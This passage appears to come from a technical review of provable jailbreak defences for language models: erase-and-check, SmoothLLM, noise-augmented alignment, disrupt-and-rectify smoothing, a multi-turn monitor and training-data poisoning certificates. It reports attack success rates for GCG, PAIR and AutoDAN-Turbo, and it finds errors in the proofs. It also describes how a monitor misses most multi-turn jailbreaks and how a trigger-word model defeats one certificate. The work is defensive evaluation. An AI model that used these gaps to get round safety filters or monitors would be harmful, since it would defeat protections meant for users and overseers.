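| DeepSeek-r1 32B | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| Phi-4 14B | 24 | 38 | 20 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56 | 49 | 43 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 |

Neither defence changed the average much, and the choice of model affected it far more. Erasing more text did not help: the success rate was 13.16% at all three depths. These results don't contradict either theorem. When a jailbreak has no short suffix, erasing the end of the prompt does not recover a plain harmful request, and SmoothLLM's vote only amplifies the model's existing tendency.

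Pratap and colleagues emphasise the rise in success rate from 24% to 38% on Phi-4, which they attribute to character noise weakening the model's refusals, but the evidence for this is thin. Erase-and-check, as published, only decides whether to block a prompt, so it cannot make a model answer a prompt it would otherwise refuse. Yet with this defence the success rate on DeepSeek-r1 rose from 0% to 11%. That increase must come from variation in the model's answers, errors by the judge or the auditors' implementation, and any of these could also account for much of the rise on Phi-4. The p-value for Phi-4 is about 0.03, and the audit compared 30 pairs of models and defences without correcting for multiple tests.

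The audit's account of erase-and-check has another gap. It describes 283 records in which every erased version was unsafe and counts 91 of them as jailbreaks that the defence missed. If "unsafe" means that the filter flagged those versions, the defence should have blocked all 283. The audit is also a preprint, and a language model judged the answers, with three people checking a subset of its labels. The broad finding is better supported than these details because it follows from the theorems' conditions.

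The audit also tested a monitor that examines a conversation after every turn, using 6,000 conversations that spread the request over four turns. Jailbreaks succeeded in 42.1% of them. The monitor missed 87.9% of these jailbreaks and flagged 15.1% of the conversations without a successful one. Its guarantee of fast detection assumes that harmful turns score higher than harmless ones. That guarantee belongs to a stopping rule that the auditors chose because the monitor's designers had not specified one, so the result is only a partial test of the original system.

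### A theorem that its own proof contradicts

The audit does not cover three guarantees from 2026, and the measurements reported for them below come from their designers. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) first train the model to recognise harmful requests when some of the user's tokens are hidden. They then hide a random selection of tokens, check whether the model would refuse, and repeat this 100,000 times. The certificate is meant to guarantee that the majority answer stays the same if an attacker replaces up to r tokens.

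Let ρ be the probability that a random selection contains none of the r replaced tokens. The attacker can affect only the other selections, so the leading answer's share can fall by at most 1 − ρ and its competitor's can rise by at most 1 − ρ. The proof correctly concludes that the lead must exceed

2(1 − ρ) = 2 − 2ρ.

But the theorem and the program require a lead of only 1 − 2ρ, which is lower by exactly 1.

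Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, the program keeps seven of them, and the attacker replaces one. Then ρ is 0.3. The theorem requires a lead above 0.4, but its proof requires one above 1.4, and no lead can exceed 1. A model that refuses unless it sees a certain trigger word is a counterexample to the theorem. It refuses on every selection from the original prompt, so the lead is 1 and the theorem certifies the refusal. But if the attacker replaces one token with the trigger, 70% of selections contain it, so the majority answer changes. Cheng and colleagues use a model of this kind to argue that their bound is tight.

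The table compares the median radii they report with the largest radius that either condition could certify for a long prompt if all 100,000 votes agreed. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Tokens kept (%) | Reported median radius | Largest under the stated condition | Largest under the proof's condition | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
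| 10 | 28 | 90 | 6 | 34.2 |
| 30 | 21 | 26 | 1 | 56.1 |
| 60 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 67.2 |
| 70 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 67.9 |
| 90 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 68.3 |

Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70% of tokens, but at that rate the proof supports no certificate, even for one replaced token. The radii reported at 60% and 70% are too large even under the theorem's faulty condition. In their main comparison, the average radius at 70% is between 14.3 and 15.2. Under that condition, certifying a radius of 14 would take more than 140 million unanimous votes, so the theorem's error cannot be the only problem with the published figures.

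Correcting the condition is easy, but the certificates would then be useful only when the model sees very little of the prompt. The defence may still stop attacks in practice. Cheng and colleagues report that it cut GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%, a measurement that does not depend on the theorem. However, their text misreports SmoothLLM's certified accuracy as 4.2%, where their table lists 62.1%.

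### Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a step to SmoothLLM. After randomly changing each copy, the program rewrites it as normal text, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing it, and then takes a vote. Their theorem says that the vote refuses with probability at least 1 − ε if a single copy leads to a refusal with probability at least

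½ + √(ln(1/ε)/(2N)).

This is a correct application of Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages. An exact calculation with the binomial formula gives a better bound, although Lin and colleagues call theirs tight. With 11 copies and ε = 0.05, the theorem requires a refusal probability of about 87% per copy, whereas the binomial formula requires about 73%.

Neither formula establishes the refusal probability for an attacked prompt. Lin and colleagues assume that it grows at least in proportion to the share of text changed. They call the rate of growth a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on the rate of change, not a lower one. If a jailbreak keeps its meaning after the rewriting step, the refusal probability may hardly rise, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing.

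Their experiments also compare the new method with the older defences. The table gives attack success rates for two models and the percentage of harmless prompts whose instructions the model followed. AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attack that combines several jailbreak strategies.

| Model and defence | GCG (%) | PAIR (%) | AutoDAN-Turbo (%) | Instructions followed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, none | 95.2 | 98 | 80 | 38.1 |
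| Vicuna, erase-and-check | 0 | 6 | 37 | 19.3 |
| Vicuna, SmoothLLM | 8.6 | 52 | 52 | 19.8 |
| Vicuna, disrupt-and-rectify | 0 | 20 | 38 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5, none | 19.4 | 32 | 60 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5, erase-and-check | 10.3 | 6 | 34 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5, SmoothLLM | 12.0 | 24 | 53 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5, disrupt-and-rectify | 1.0 | 10 | 38 | 58.0 |

The new method preserves far more of the models' usefulness than either older defence. Robey and colleagues say SmoothLLM reduces normal performance only slightly, but in these tests it roughly halved the share of instructions followed. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 38% of the time, so many attacked prompts did not meet the theorem's condition, although the paper's title includes the word "guaranteed". When PAIR could adapt to the defence, its success rate against disrupt-and-rectify smoothing rose only slightly, from 20% to 22% on Vicuna and from 10% to 12%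 on Qwen2.5.

GCG's 10.3% success rate against erase-and-check on Qwen2.5 does not refute the defense's theorem, because the filter may have missed the requests even without the suffixes, or the suffixes may have been longer than the erase limit.

### Poisoning certificates for generated text

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, certify against changes to training data instead of changes to prompts. They split the data into separate parts, train one model on each, and let the models vote on every token or phrase. An attacker who changes one training example can affect only one model's vote. The certificate needs no assumption about how the attack works, because the proof lets the attacker choose the affected vote freely.

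Their method distinguishes between changing an answer and producing a particular harmful one. Suppose ten models cast five votes for answer A, four for B and one for a harmful answer, H. Changing one vote from A to B changes the result. Making H win takes three changes, two from A and one from B, which leave three votes for A, three for B and four for H. A certificate against H can therefore cover a larger attack than a certificate that the answer stays A. But the user has to name the harmful output in advance, and the same advice in different words would count as a different output.

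In the largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of software tool use among 500 models. They treated every valid tool call as harmful except the one the system chose. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system produce one of those harmful calls. The system chose the correct tool only 67% of the time, so some certificates protect wrong choices. Each response took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

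The guarantees cover much less when there are fewer models and longer answers. With 20 models trained on human preference data, the basic method certified an average of about six tokens against any change when the attacker altered one example, and at most half a token when the attacker altered nine. Early tokens matter especially because every later token depends on them. The certified length against a specified harmful continuation was 20 to 25 tokens for one altered example and 8 to 9 for nine.

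Ghitu and Wicker also altered 10% of the preference data, far more than these certificates cover. For the attack that worked best against a single model, voting reduced the success rate from 48.9% to 5.73%. This is an experimental result for one kind of attack and does not extend the proven limits. The certificates also don't cover jailbreak prompts or tampering with the pretrained model that all the voting models share.

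An extension covers attackers who must keep the harmful output in place over several turns of a conversation, and it reports much larger guarantees. Its printed formula lets the attacker change only models that already vote for the harmful output. The proof excludes those models, because changing them would gain the attacker nothing, and considers only changes to the others. If the program follows the printed formula, it leaves out the changes an attacker would make, and the multi-turn guarantees could be too large.
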